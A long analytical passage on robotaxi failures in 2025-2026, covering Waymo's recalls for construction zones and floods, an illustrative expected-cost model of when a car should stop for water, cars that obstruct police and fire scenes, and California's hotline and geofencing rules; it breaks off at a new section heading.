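Closed lanes are common and traffic law covers them, so a car that enters one has usually broken a written requirement. The wet concrete on Golden Gate Avenue made the car's mistake visible and expensive, but if the lane was closed, the car would have made the same mistake after the concrete had set. It would still have driven into a work area, possibly one with people in it, though it would have driven out the other end and nobody would have photographed it.

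Robotaxis can miss clear signs of road construction. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo described thirteen cases of its cars entering freeway construction zones. Six happened in Phoenix in April 2026, when cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones marking a lane closure.

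Waymo said that in the Bay Area cases its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The first is a perception failure and the second a decision failure, since a car can detect every cone and still drive between two of them to avoid another hazard. Waymo addressed both by improving the recognition of construction zones, giving them more weight against other hazards, and making the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one.

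All the affected cars had the new software by 29 June. California's DMV still barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November because of continuing incidents, including entries into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every state. These incidents involved different cars on a different kind of road, three years after the Cruise incident, so they can't show what happened on Golden Gate Avenue, but they do make it believable that a car could drive past clear markings.

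The repair test is whether fixing one element alone would have prevented the failure. For the Cruise car, the result depends on what stood in the street. If cones or signs closed the lane and the software missed them, it was a perception failure, because the planner's existing rules on closed lanes would have kept the car out had the software detected them. If the software recognised the closure and the planner steered through a gap, it was a decision failure.

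In the remaining version, nothing marked the lane as closed, so the car needed a rule against driving onto soft surfaces and a way to recognise them. If Cruise had neither, its engineers would have had to add both, as with the trench that nobody had thought of. This is the only version in which a gap in the specification contributed to the failure.

Cruise afterwards called the place a construction area, so something around the site probably identified it as one. That makes the first two versions, in which the car missed or mishandled a closure, slightly more likely than the one in which the concrete alone caused the failure. Telling the first two apart would require the car's logs.

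### The San Antonio flood and recall 26E026

Two flash flood warnings, both tagged as a "considerable" threat, were in effect in the San Antonio area on 20 April 2026, and rescuers carried out at least one swift-water rescue north-east of the airport, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that during the heavy rain, an unoccupied Waymo car entered floodwater, which washed it into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt. Recovering the car took most of a day, with access by a trail along the creek.

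The recall report gives an account less favorable to Waymo than the one the company gave at the time. A Waymo spokesman said then that the car "was caught in the rising waters", according to Government Technology. His wording suggests bad luck, with water rising around a car on a passable road.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that the car came to an untraversable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit, "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The general defect is that on higher-speed roads a Waymo car "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". This account embarrasses the company, so it deserves more trust than the spokesman's.

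The recall covered 3,791 of Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, and the company estimated that all of them had the defect. Any of them could therefore have done what the San Antonio car did in the same place, and the failure was not due to a dirty camera or broken sensor on that one car. Waymo restricted its operations on the day of the incident, and its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. Waymo left the form's space for describing the cause blank.

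NHTSA's summary of the flooding problem left out an important detail, that the car had detected the water. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo dated 11 May, the agency described the problem as software that may let the car slow and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. Newspapers quoted the summary widely, and anyone who read only that could reasonably have concluded that Waymo's cars couldn't detect floods.

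*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes a Waymo spokesperson as saying the problem was "specific to higher-speed roadways". If the cars could not detect water, the problem should have appeared on slow streets too. A defect that appears only on fast roads also fits better with cars that detect the same water everywhere but have a planner that treats it differently depending on the road.

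A competing explanation is that speed also makes perception harder. With gentle braking of 3 metres per second squared, a car needs about 21 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 53 metres from 40 mph. On the faster road it has to assess the water from more than twice as far away, where the evidence is poorer. That could explain a late or hesitant detection, but it explains less well why a car that had already slowed, and was getting a better view as it approached, still drove in.

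The report also indicates that Waymo had foreseen floods, although the company's published texts name neither floods nor standing water. Its software could evidently flag water that might be impassable, and its planner responded by slowing the car, which was inadequate on fast roads. According to Government Technology, Waymo had also previously halted service in Phoenix because of floods.

### When is it worth stopping?

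A small calculation shows how a car could detect the same water on two roads and stop on only one. The numbers are invented, and the calculation is not Waymo's method, which the company has not published.

Let *p* be the probability that the water is too deep to cross, given what the software has perceived. Driving into deep water has a loss of 100, in arbitrary units. Stopping in front of shallow water has a loss of *C*, because the car blocks a lane for no reason and another driver might run into it. Driving through shallow water and stopping in front of deep water both have a loss of zero.

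The expected cost of driving on is 100*p*, and the expected cost of stopping is *C*(1 − *p*). The car should stop when

100*p* > *C*(1 − *p*), which is the same as *p* > *C* / (100 + *C*).

On a slow street, a needless stop is a nuisance, so let *C* be 5, which gives a threshold of 5/105, or about 0.05. On a fast road, where drivers behind may not expect a stationary car, let *C* be 25, which raises the threshold to 25/125, or 0.20.

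Suppose the software puts the chance of deep water at 0.10. Driving on has an expected penalty of 10 on either road. On the slow street, stopping has an expected penalty of 4.5, so the car stops. On the fast road, the expected penalty for stopping is 22.5, so the car drives on into the water. The perception is identical in both cases, and the planner follows its rule correctly.

The fast-road result looks wrong partly because the calculation raised the penalty for stopping on the faster road but left the penalty for entering the water at 100. Waymo's recall report gives loss of control as the danger of entering a flooded road, and that is surely worse at 40 mph than at 25. If the penalty for entering deep water on the fast road is 500, the threshold falls to 25/525, the same as on the slow street. A planner that counts the extra danger of stopping on a fast road but not the extra danger of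 the water will accept a higher chance of entering deep water where doing so is most dangerous.

Slowing down should also lower the threshold for stopping. Once the car is crawling, drivers behind have already had to brake, so stopping adds less danger than it would have from full speed. If slowing reduces *C* from 25 to 8, the threshold falls to about 0.07, and the car should stop even if its estimate of the depth hasn't changed.

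| Situation | Cost of entering deep water | Cost of a needless stop (*C*) | Stop when *p* exceeds | Action at *p* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow street | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | Stop |
| Fast road | 100 | 25 | 0.20 | Drive on |
| Fast road, entry cost raised for speed | 500 | 25 | 0.05 | Stop |
| Fast road, after slowing to a crawl | 100 | 8 | 0.07 | Stop |

The San Antonio car slowed and then drove into the floodwater. This is hard to justify, because slowing is useful when it gives the car more time to assess the hazard or makes stopping safer, and a planner gets neither benefit if it then carries on with the choice it made at full speed.

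### Which repair would have kept the Waymo car out?

The recall wording rules out the simplest perception failure, in which the software mistakes a flood for a wet road. But the word "potentially" is consistent with the car reporting either a flood with high confidence or, as in the example, a small chance of one.

If the car detected impassable water with high confidence, the fault was fairly clearly in its planner or its written requirements. If the requirements were to stop for impassable water, the planner failed to follow them, which is a decision failure. If they were only to slow down on fast roads, the planner followed them and the rule was wrong. ISO 21448 would count that as an insufficiency of specification, even though no condition was missing from anyone's list. Waymo has not published the rule, so outsiders can't tell which failure occurred, but a better view of the water would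 not have helped in either case.

If the estimate was about 0.10, any one of several changes would have prevented the failure. Better sensing could have raised the estimate to 0.90, which is above every threshold in the table. A better account of the costs, or a flat rule against entering water of unknown depth, could have lowered the threshold. The failure then has no single cause, as with the trench reported at 40% confidence.

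On balance, the evidence suggests that the fault lay in the planner or the rule it was following. Waymo described the defect as a wrong response to a detection, said it was limited to one class of road, and reported that the car had slowed, which means the detection had reached the planner and affected what it did. "Decision failure" is a fair label for San Antonio, though the decision may have been written into the rules beforehand.

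### Keeping the cars away from water

Waymo's first remedy limited the conditions in which its cars could operate but left the software unchanged, so a car that still met floodwater would have had the same faulty response. According to the recall report, from 20 April Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. In its California filing, Waymo reserves the right to impose adjustable limits of this sort.

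That is a reasonable thing to do in an afternoon, but it makes safety depend on knowing where the water will be. Waymo didn't know this in Atlanta a month later, when storms flooded parts of the city on 20 May and an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road and got stuck. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the flooding had begun before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. The company added that it also monitors other inputs, but evidently none of them kept the car off the road in time.

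One of the newspaper's videographers, Rachael Knudsen, was riding in another Waymo car that day. Her commute, which should have taken about 20 minutes, took two and a half hours. The car first tried to pull over for safety but drove into a flooded church car park, and a Waymo agent had to reverse it out remotely. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road near Morehouse College at normal speed, jerked, stopped for five to ten minutes and then got out on its own. Finally, it got stuck under a bridge. Knudsen said cars in the left lane were getting through easily, but hers took the right lane, where the water was deeper. An agent reversed it again.

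These episodes differ from the one in San Antonio, where the car slowed because it had detected the water. Near Morehouse College, by Knudsen's account, the car did not slow at all, which suggests that the software either missed the water or classified it as shallow enough to cross. The car park episode is worse in a way, since pulling over is supposed to make a car safer, and this car pulled over in a flooded place. A passenger can't see what the software detected, so none of this is certain. But the recall concerned detected water on higher-speed roads, which doesn't include a church car park, so Waymo had at least one flood problem that the recall did not describe.

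Waymo responded by narrowing its operations again. It suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Service in San Antonio had been paused since late April. CBS News later listed all five cities as places where the cars had trouble avoiding flooded streets, but Transport Topics described cars entering floods only in San Antonio and Atlanta. In the other three cities, the pause seems to have been a precaution against severe weather.

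Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, told Transport Topics that pausing was right in the short term, but that in the long term a robotaxi service has to work in bad weather because the rest of the world does. He expected Waymo to need much more data on floods, probably from supervised or manual driving. That data would be hard to collect safely, since the most useful examples come from roads too dangerous to drive on.

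### The software update and the San Francisco storms

In its letter of 11 May, NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and required an amended report describing one. What is publicly known about Waymo's eventual changes comes mostly from the local press in San Antonio, where the company began carrying passengers again in September. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) lists faster reactions to changing weather, better detection of floodwater, and software that adjusts the car's navigation in response. KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) also mentions floodwater detection. By October, Waymo said it had fixed the issues, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

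Better detection makes sense for the San Antonio car, which had already detected the flood, if its original estimate was weak. It makes sense for Atlanta whatever happened in San Antonio. The change to navigation could be the planner repair that the recall wording calls for, but the description is too vague to tell. Neither CultureMap nor KSAT gives a detection rate, a depth limit or a rule for when the car must stop, so outsiders could check the claim that the problem was fixed only by seeing how the cars handled the next storm.

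On 18 November, water spouted from manhole covers in San Francisco and flooded two lanes of Oak Street, beside the Panhandle park. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reported that a Waymo car stopped in front of the spouting water and blocked one of the few lanes still open to traffic. Another was disabled in a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes a video of a car stopped in the middle of a flooded crosswalk while other drivers went around it. Waymo paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m.

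The Oak Street car made the opposite error to the one in San Antonio. If the lane was as passable as Barmann reported, the car stopped for water it could have driven through or around, and delayed the drivers behind it (*C* in the example). One would expect this error from software that has become more sensitive to water or quicker to stop for it. Lowering the threshold for stopping prevents some bad entries but causes some needless stops, and only a better estimate of depth can reduce both.

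That reading fits Oak Street better than Bayshore Boulevard. A car disabled in a flooded section may have driven in and failed there, repeating the old error, or the water may have risen around it after it stopped. The two cars might even have been running the same software with the same threshold but encountered different flood conditions. Either way, Waymo's cars were still getting into trouble with floods a month after the company had said the issues were fixed.

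When more storms approached the following week, Waymo paused its Bay Area service rather than rely on its cars to decide whether to drive. The pause began at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, before the worst of the weather, and followed several days of talks with the city. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote in a blog post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The mayor was already asking residents to avoid unnecessary travel, so the pause probably disrupted the city less than it would have on an ordinary Monday.

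A pause like this works for floods that somebody can forecast. After the Atlanta storm, the Journal-Constitution asked Waymo how a car would respond to a road flooded by something other than weather, such as a broken water main. Waymo did not answer. It could not use a weather forecast to pause service there in advance, so the first car to arrive would have to assess the water on its own.

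## Reading a scene from its parts: fires, police lines and ambulances

A house fire, like a burst water main, starts without warning, so the first robotaxi to arrive has to assess the street on its own. Unlike wet concrete, almost everything at a fire is a common sight in a city. Perception software can learn to recognise fire engines, cones, flares and people in uniform individually. They are harder to interpret together, because they change one another's meaning and the rules that apply on the street.

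### Familiar parts, different rules

An ambulance at the kerb with its lights flashing often means only that its crew is in a building nearby, and traffic can pass slowly. A row of flares across the lane behind it means the street is closed. Perception software reports the ambulance and the flares as objects with positions and speeds, but the car has to infer the closure from where those objects are relative to one another and to the lane.

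Engineers can't write these inferences down one at a time. A scene may include flashing lights, cones, flares, tape, hoses, smoke, a vehicle parked across the lane and a person giving hand signals. Each of these eight cues can be present or absent, which gives 256 combinations, not counting differences in where the cones stand or which way the person is facing.

A police officer directing traffic at a junction is a much simpler scene, and even there the traffic light can lose its usual meaning:

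| Traffic light | Officer | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | None | Go |
| Red | Waves the car on | Go |
| Green | Signals the car to stop | Stop |
| Green | Signalled a stop, now hidden behind a lorry | Stay stopped |
| Green | Signalled a stop, has since left the junction | Go |

In the last two rows, the car's cameras record the same picture, a green light and no officer, but the right actions are opposite. The car can choose correctly only if it remembers the officer and roughly estimates where the officer went.

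A Waymo car apparently misread a junction controlled by an officer on 8 May 2026. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which describes the company's recall filing, the car stopped when the officer signalled it to. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies is a car-enthusiast site, but Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* also reports a November recall over intersections where people direct traffic by hand. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet, and Waymo had finished updating them by early November.

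The car had recognised and obeyed the officer's signal, so it had a rule about officers. But it failed to keep the instruction in its model of the scene for a few seconds after the officer disappeared from view. This was mainly a perception failure, although a written rule that a stop signal lasts until somebody cancels it might also have prevented it.

Traffic law covers police directions, closed streets and approaching sirens, so an operator can't easily claim that no written requirement applied. A car can make three mistakes around an emergency: entering a scene that responders have closed, blocking a responder's path, or failing to yield to a moving emergency vehicle. What it should do depends on which mistake it is at risk of making. Stopping whenever it is unsure will usually keep a car out of a fire scene, but makes it more likely to block an ambulance.

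### Driving into a closed scene

In late December 2025, a Waymo car made a wrong turn on Melrose Avenue in Hollywood, drove past road flares and entered an area near Van Ness that the Los Angeles Fire Department had closed for a fire. Witnesses told KABC that the car stayed inside for about ten minutes before it made a U-turn and left (*Waymo car drives into active fire scene in Hollywood*, 2025). It appeared to have at least one passenger. KABC's report includes no explanation from Waymo.

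In the safety plan it filed a month later, Waymo described cars that detect emergency scenes from far enough away to avoid them. This car turned away only after it had entered the scene. Its software may have missed the flares, or it may have recognised them and steered past them anyway. Only someone with the logs could tell which happened, but there is already a rule for streets that firefighters have closed.

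Waymo did explain an earlier incident in downtown Los Angeles. At about 3:40 a.m. on 28 November 2025, one of its cars carried a passenger through a police scene at First Street and Broadway, where officers were arresting a suspect after chasing a stolen vehicle. A Waymo spokesperson said the car had come to a street that police vehicles blocked, then turned into an area that was not blocked off, where other vehicles were also travelling, according to KABC's *Waymo self-driving taxi takes passenger through active police scene in downtown LA* (2025).

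If that is right, the car correctly identified the blocked street and drove around it, as it would around a delivery lorry. A person would probably have inferred from the patrol cars that the next street might be dangerous too, although the other drivers there evidently hadn't, and the police had left that way in open. The car could have labelled every object correctly without inferring from them together that there might be danger nearby.

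On 20 November 2026 a Waymo car crossed police tape in Phoenix, Arizona, where officers were investigating a crash that had seriously injured two people. Christiansen (2026), in *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*, reported for the local Fox station that the car entered a blocked intersection and that Waymo's support staff then guided it out remotely. Police and Waymo disagree about how the car got into the intersection. *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene, Prompting Safety Concerns* (2026), from the small local news site The Phoenix Focal, gives both accounts.

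Police said the car drove through the yellow tape and got stuck in the intersection. Waymo said the empty car had stopped while trying to turn right beside a police SUV, and that an officer then tied tape from a traffic pole to the SUV's rear bumper. The tape came off the bumper and fell onto the road in front of the car, which inched forward. The officer stepped out and signalled it to stop. It stopped, and after a call to Waymo it backed up and took another route.

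Waymo's version still shows the same weakness as the crash in May. In both cases, the car moved after the visible sign of a restriction disappeared, although the restriction was still in force. Waymo's version makes the error look less serious, since nobody expects a vehicle to stop for a strip of plastic on the ground. But an officer had tied that tape in front of the car moments before, and a human driver who had watched would have known that the junction was still closed.

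A closed scene can also move, as in a *traffic break*, where patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were running one on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that they could clear debris, and a driverless Waymo tried to get past them. According to the Highway Patrol's account in Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, several officers used their vehicles to block the car until it complied and stayed back with the other traffic.

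A traffic break has no cones, tape or fixed boundary. The lane ahead of the patrol cars is dry and has nothing in it that would stop a car. Hogan admits his first one confused him, but he slowed down anyway because a police car swerving with its lights on was clearly a signal not to overtake. Andrew Hawkins, a transport journalist, gave a different explanation in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), saying that the car had failed to detect some of an officer's hand motions. He added that remote assistance is less useful on a freeway. A car at 70 mph covers about 31 metres every second, so it travels nearly 100 metres during even a three-second wait for an answer.

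The traffic break contributed to California's freeway ban in November, although the DMV based its finding of an "imminent hazard" on the cars repeatedly entering construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Before it lifts the restriction, the department also wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to emergency vehicles (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

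### Standing in a responder's way

San Francisco's firefighters complained about driverless cars blocking their engines years before firefighters elsewhere in the country did. According to Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting*, Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told a House hearing in 2023 that driverless cars were obstructing the city's police and firefighters. Cruise and Waymo were both running driverless cars there at the time.

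Mariano Elias of the fire department said in July 2026 that it had 31 internal documents on incidents with autonomous vehicles. An officer writes each one and sends it to a deputy chief, who takes it up with the companies. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) quotes the figure without a breakdown by year or company, so it is unclear how many of the incidents happened in 2022 and 2023, or how many involved Cruise.

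Elias also described what happens when a fire engine meets a Waymo car "nose to nose" on a street too narrow to pass. The car "realizes our sirens are on but stops", he said. He was inferring this from the car's behaviour, but a car that stops as a siren approaches has probably detected it. Drivers on a wide road are supposed to pull over and stop, but a car that stops on a narrow street without first getting out of the way still blocks the engine. The car may have a bad rule (stop for sirens), or its planner may be applying a good rule badly. In either case, a better siren detector would not help the engine get past.

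The best-documented obstruction happened in Austin, Texas, at about 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, after a shooting at a bar on West Sixth Street killed three people and injured more than a dozen. A Waymo car on its way to pick up a passenger ended up across the road in front of an ambulance. An officer spoke to the company through the car's external speaker, got in and drove it away. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* reports Waymo's statement that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way and that the officer helped.

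Robert Luckritz, the head of the area's emergency medical services, said his crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he did not believe the car had affected any patient's outcome. Police said moving the car took a few minutes, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026), which covered a city council committee meeting in April. Both statements can be true if other crews arrived by another route or before the car was in the road, which would also explain why the delay did no harm. On a call with only one ambulance, the same few minutes would have delayed the patient's care.

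If Waymo's account is right, the car's perception was adequate but its decision was bad. It detected that it had to get out of the way, then began a U-turn, which puts a car broadside across the road for several seconds and leaves it there if anything interrupts the turn. The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian* reports that the officer moved the car into a nearby parking garage, which would have been a better place to go. The video doesn't confirm Waymo's account, though. A car stopped across the road and rolling slowly forward could be halfway through a U-turn, or it could have stopped there for another reason.

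In Dallas, a deputy constable had to get into the driver's seat, as someone did in Austin, and move an empty Waymo car out of the way of crews responding to a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reported this on 4 June, when body-camera video came out.

The evidence for another Austin case is much weaker. AutoSpies describes a hotel guest's video of an empty Waymo car in a slow standoff on 14 September 2026 with a fire engine trying to turn into the hotel's driveway. No established news outlet appears to have confirmed it. The story is believable because it fits what Elias said about San Francisco, but the account of who moved and when comes only from one person's recording.

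### Yielding to a vehicle on the move

Of these tasks, yielding to an emergency vehicle has the clearest rule and allows the least time. The car has to locate a siren, often before it can see the vehicle, work out which way the vehicle is going, and get out of the way. According to ABC7 San Francisco, a driverless Cruise car collided with a fire engine in the city in 2023, and the crash sent the car's passenger to hospital.

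A robotaxi can collide with a fire engine without having failed to yield. In December 2025 Waymo filed two crash reports with NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, in which its car was stopped at a red light. In Los Angeles, the other vehicle was a fire truck turning right with its siren on, and in San Francisco it was a fire engine driving straight through the junction. Both reports list property damage and no injuries. Waiting at a red light breaks no obvious rule, although a careful driver might have crept out of the way if there was room.

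At the same Austin meeting, first responders said that autonomous cars usually obey traffic signals but had several times disregarded officers directing traffic. An officer's directions override the lights, so this is a kind of failure to yield, and it points to the same weakness as the hand-signal recall.

### The federal letter of July 2026

On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, head of the federal regulator, wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. His letter (NHTSA, 2026) describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He called "the inability to detect and appropriately respond to such situations" a "functional insufficiency" and wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or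 extreme 'edge cases.'"

The ISO 21448 term "functional insufficiency" covers incomplete specification as well as poor performance, so Morrison's use of it leaves open whether the cause was a missing rule, a bad detector or a bad decision. His phrase about detecting and responding also includes all three, but he did reject the argument from rarity.

If only one in 10,000 of Waymo's 450,000 weekly trips passed an active emergency scene, the fleet would encounter such scenes 45 times a week. An individual driver might go months without seeing a closed street full of fire engines, but for a company with thousands of cars it is routine.

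Emergency scenes are still *unlisted*, however often they occur. Waymo's declared operating conditions don't mention fires or police lines, and the letter did not change that. But Waymo's safety plan mentions emergency scenes, its declaration includes every street and every hour, and traffic law supplies the rules. An operator that left "fire scene" out of its declaration therefore can't claim on that basis that nobody could have expected its cars to handle one.

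### What followed the letter

The letter named no company, set no performance standard and created no new obligation, as Fischer (2026) notes in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, a review for the law firm Holland & Knight. Morrison said the agency would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear the developers' solutions. Neither the agency nor the companies seem to have published what the developers offered.

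After the Austin shooting, Waymo gave city and state officials a confidential overview and promised to improve its emergency response procedures, but sent no one to the council committee's meeting. It began the hand-signal update in mid-September. According to AutoSpies, the recall papers came out only in November partly because the company and the regulator had been discussing how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. The letter did not mention hand signals, so the update doesn't address any of the letter's specific complaints.

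On 30 July NHTSA announced a package that mostly makes it easier to put driverless vehicles on the road. Fischer reports that it also included work on a national performance standard and a public docket for new guidance on topics including emergency responders. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes rules Texas had already introduced, which require operators to have a licence and an emergency response plan.

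Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a bill that would turn some of the letter into law. Operators would have to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and keep their cars out of an area for up to 72 hours on official notice. The agency would have two years to write minimum standards for how the cars must support responders, and companies that don't comply would face civil penalties. San Francisco's mayor, fire chief and police chief backed the bill.

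### California's hotline and geofences

Mullin's hotline and exclusion notices resemble duties that California already imposes. The relevant provisions of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) took effect on 1 July 2026 and apply to cars that operate with nobody at the wheel. Each company must run a free telephone line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds. Each car must also carry a two-way voice device that lets an official standing beside it reach a remote operator within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it. Police and firefighters must have access to any manual override and training in how to use it.

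The hotline shortens an obstruction that has already begun, and the 30 seconds cover only the start of clearing it. In Austin, the officer reached the company through the car, but clearing the road still took a few minutes because someone then had to explain the problem, get in and drive.

A *geofence*, a boundary on a digital map that cars must stay outside, can keep them away before they reach a scene. Under the same law, a dispatcher, police officer or other emergency official can send a company a message identifying a location by address, intersection or coordinates. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The message must include an initial duration, which officials can extend. An official who wants to start using the system first notifies the company, which then has 30 business days to supply what is needed.

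An official who already knows about the fire marks the closure on the car's map, which temporarily removes that area from where the cars are allowed to operate. The car no longer has to infer the closure from flares and parked fire engines. But someone has to remember to mark it during the first minutes of an emergency.

In the two minutes that California's law allows, a car at 25 mph covers about 1.3 kilometres, so one already heading for the fire from six streets away could arrive before the company had to act. In Austin the first crews were on scene within 57 seconds. If California's law had applied there and a dispatcher had sent the message just as the crews set out, Waymo could have fully complied by directing its cars away a minute after the crews arrived.

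Some of that delay comes from people passing messages along. The law allows "commonly available communication methods", which could mean a phone call that somebody at the company has to turn into a shape on a map. Sending "avoid the area" notices directly from a city's dispatch system to the cars' routing software would save time and remove a chance to mistype an address. But the dispatcher would still have to decide how large to make the area, since an address only gives a point.

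The behaviours differ in how much a geofence can do about them:

| Behaviour | Can a geofence prevent it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a closed scene | Often | The scene stays in one place, so officials can mark it |
| Blocking a responder's path | Sometimes | It keeps cars away from the scene, but not from the route to it |
| Failing to yield to a moving vehicle | No | The siren may be kilometres from any marked area |

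Even in the first row, success depends on timing. The Hollywood car spent about ten minutes inside a closure that firefighters had already set up, so a prompt message might have kept it out or got it out sooner. In Phoenix, Waymo says, the officer put up the tape when the car was already there. A traffic break moves along the freeway, so officials would need a geofence that moved with it.

The California DMV also requires cars already inside a marked area to leave. This is usually sensible, but the cars would leave on the same streets that fire engines were using to get in. A fleet that left quickly but yielded badly could block the engines.

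### What a failure costs the company

Under the California law, the DMV can't approve an expansion of a company's operational design domain (ODD) unless the company certifies that it meets the hotline, voice-device and override requirements. Even an operator whose declared ODD never mentions emergencies has to prepare for them before it can expand that ODD. The certification doesn't cover the geofencing duty, but the DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars violate a marked area.

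Police can also issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. According to Land Line, critics complained that the law sets no consequence for receiving a notice or for failing to report one. Morrison reminded developers in the letter that human drivers who impede responders face fines and even jail.

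Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, is working on a fee for cases where an autonomous vehicle impedes an emergency response or causes a false emergency report. Chan described it as a "cost recovery fee", though ABC7 San Francisco's headline calls it a fine. A cost recovery fee would presumably cover the time of a crew and an engine, which is a small sum for a company of Waymo's size, while a fine could be based on the danger. In July the city attorney was still drafting the legislation, and Chan's office hoped it would take effect by the end of the year.

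The fee might still produce useful records. To bill the company, the city would have to record which car blocked which fire engine and for how long, and the company would have a reason to dispute any errors.

### How often does this happen?

Nobody has published a good rate for any of these behaviours. Waymo reports 53.5 million driverless miles in the San Francisco Bay Area through December 2025. Set against the fire department's 31 reports, that gives about one report per 1.7 million miles. But the reports run to July 2026 and cover every company, while the miles stop in December and are Waymo's alone. These differences inflate the rate. The department also counted only incidents that an officer wrote up, in a city much smaller than the area where Waymo drove those miles, which lowers the rate.

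Failures per mile are a poor measure of how well robotaxis handle emergency vehicles, since they don't encounter one on most miles. If a car met a working emergency vehicle once every 2,000 miles, one failure per 1.7 million miles would be one failure in about 850 encounters. To judge that rate, we would need to know how often human drivers get in the way, which fire departments don't seem to track. Some people who watched the Austin video blamed the human drivers in the next lane for also failing to make room.

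Waymo's usual safety figures count crashes, so they don't include a car that holds up an ambulance for three minutes without hitting it. Potter notes, for example, that the company claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers.

Video can make robotaxi failures seem either more or less common than they are. People film a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance, and the recording of the Interstate 280 traffic break drew more than 3.3 million views, but people rarely post clips of a robotaxi pulling over properly. The videos are therefore little help in estimating how often the cars respond correctly. They also miss failures on empty streets at night, where the only witnesses may be a fire crew too busy to film.

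Responders and officials also disagree about whether the cars are improving. Leaders of emergency services in San Francisco and Austin told federal regulators that the cars' performance was "backsliding", according to HotHardware's *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, told ABC7 San Francisco that he had seen improvements over the last couple of years, but said the companies had to do better.

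Growth in trips alone could explain part of the disagreement. If one trip in a million obstructs a responder, 450,000 trips a week produce about 23 obstructions a year. Doubling the number of trips raises that to about 47 without any car getting worse. A fire captain who counts blocked engines and a company that reports the rate per mile can therefore both be accurate. But if the responders meant by backsliding that cars now fail to follow officers' signals they would have followed a year earlier, growth wouldn't explain it.

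California should soon have better data, because the DMV's new rules require companies to report when their vehicles become immobilised and how many miles they drive. That would give a usable rate for one kind of obstruction, cars that stop and can't get going again, but the data wouldn't cover cars that drive past flares without stopping.

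## Depending on things outside the car: networks, batteries and mass events

A robotaxi can get stuck on a dry road even when its software correctly reads everything around it. Its request for help may not get through, or its battery may be nearly flat when the road to the depot is full. Mobile data, charge and a clear way out are *undeclared dependencies*, things the service needs that aren't in the operator's published list of roads and weather. One way to find them is to keep every declared condition the same, remove one other thing, and ask whether the cars would still finish their trips.

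Waymo's declared ODD excludes only widespread snow and ice, so it includes streets with no phone signal and streets with no way out. ISO 34503 covers phone signal, since it lists radio connectivity among the environmental conditions. Two crowds in San Francisco, nearly three years apart, showed what the cars needed from outside.

### Cruise in North Beach, August 2023

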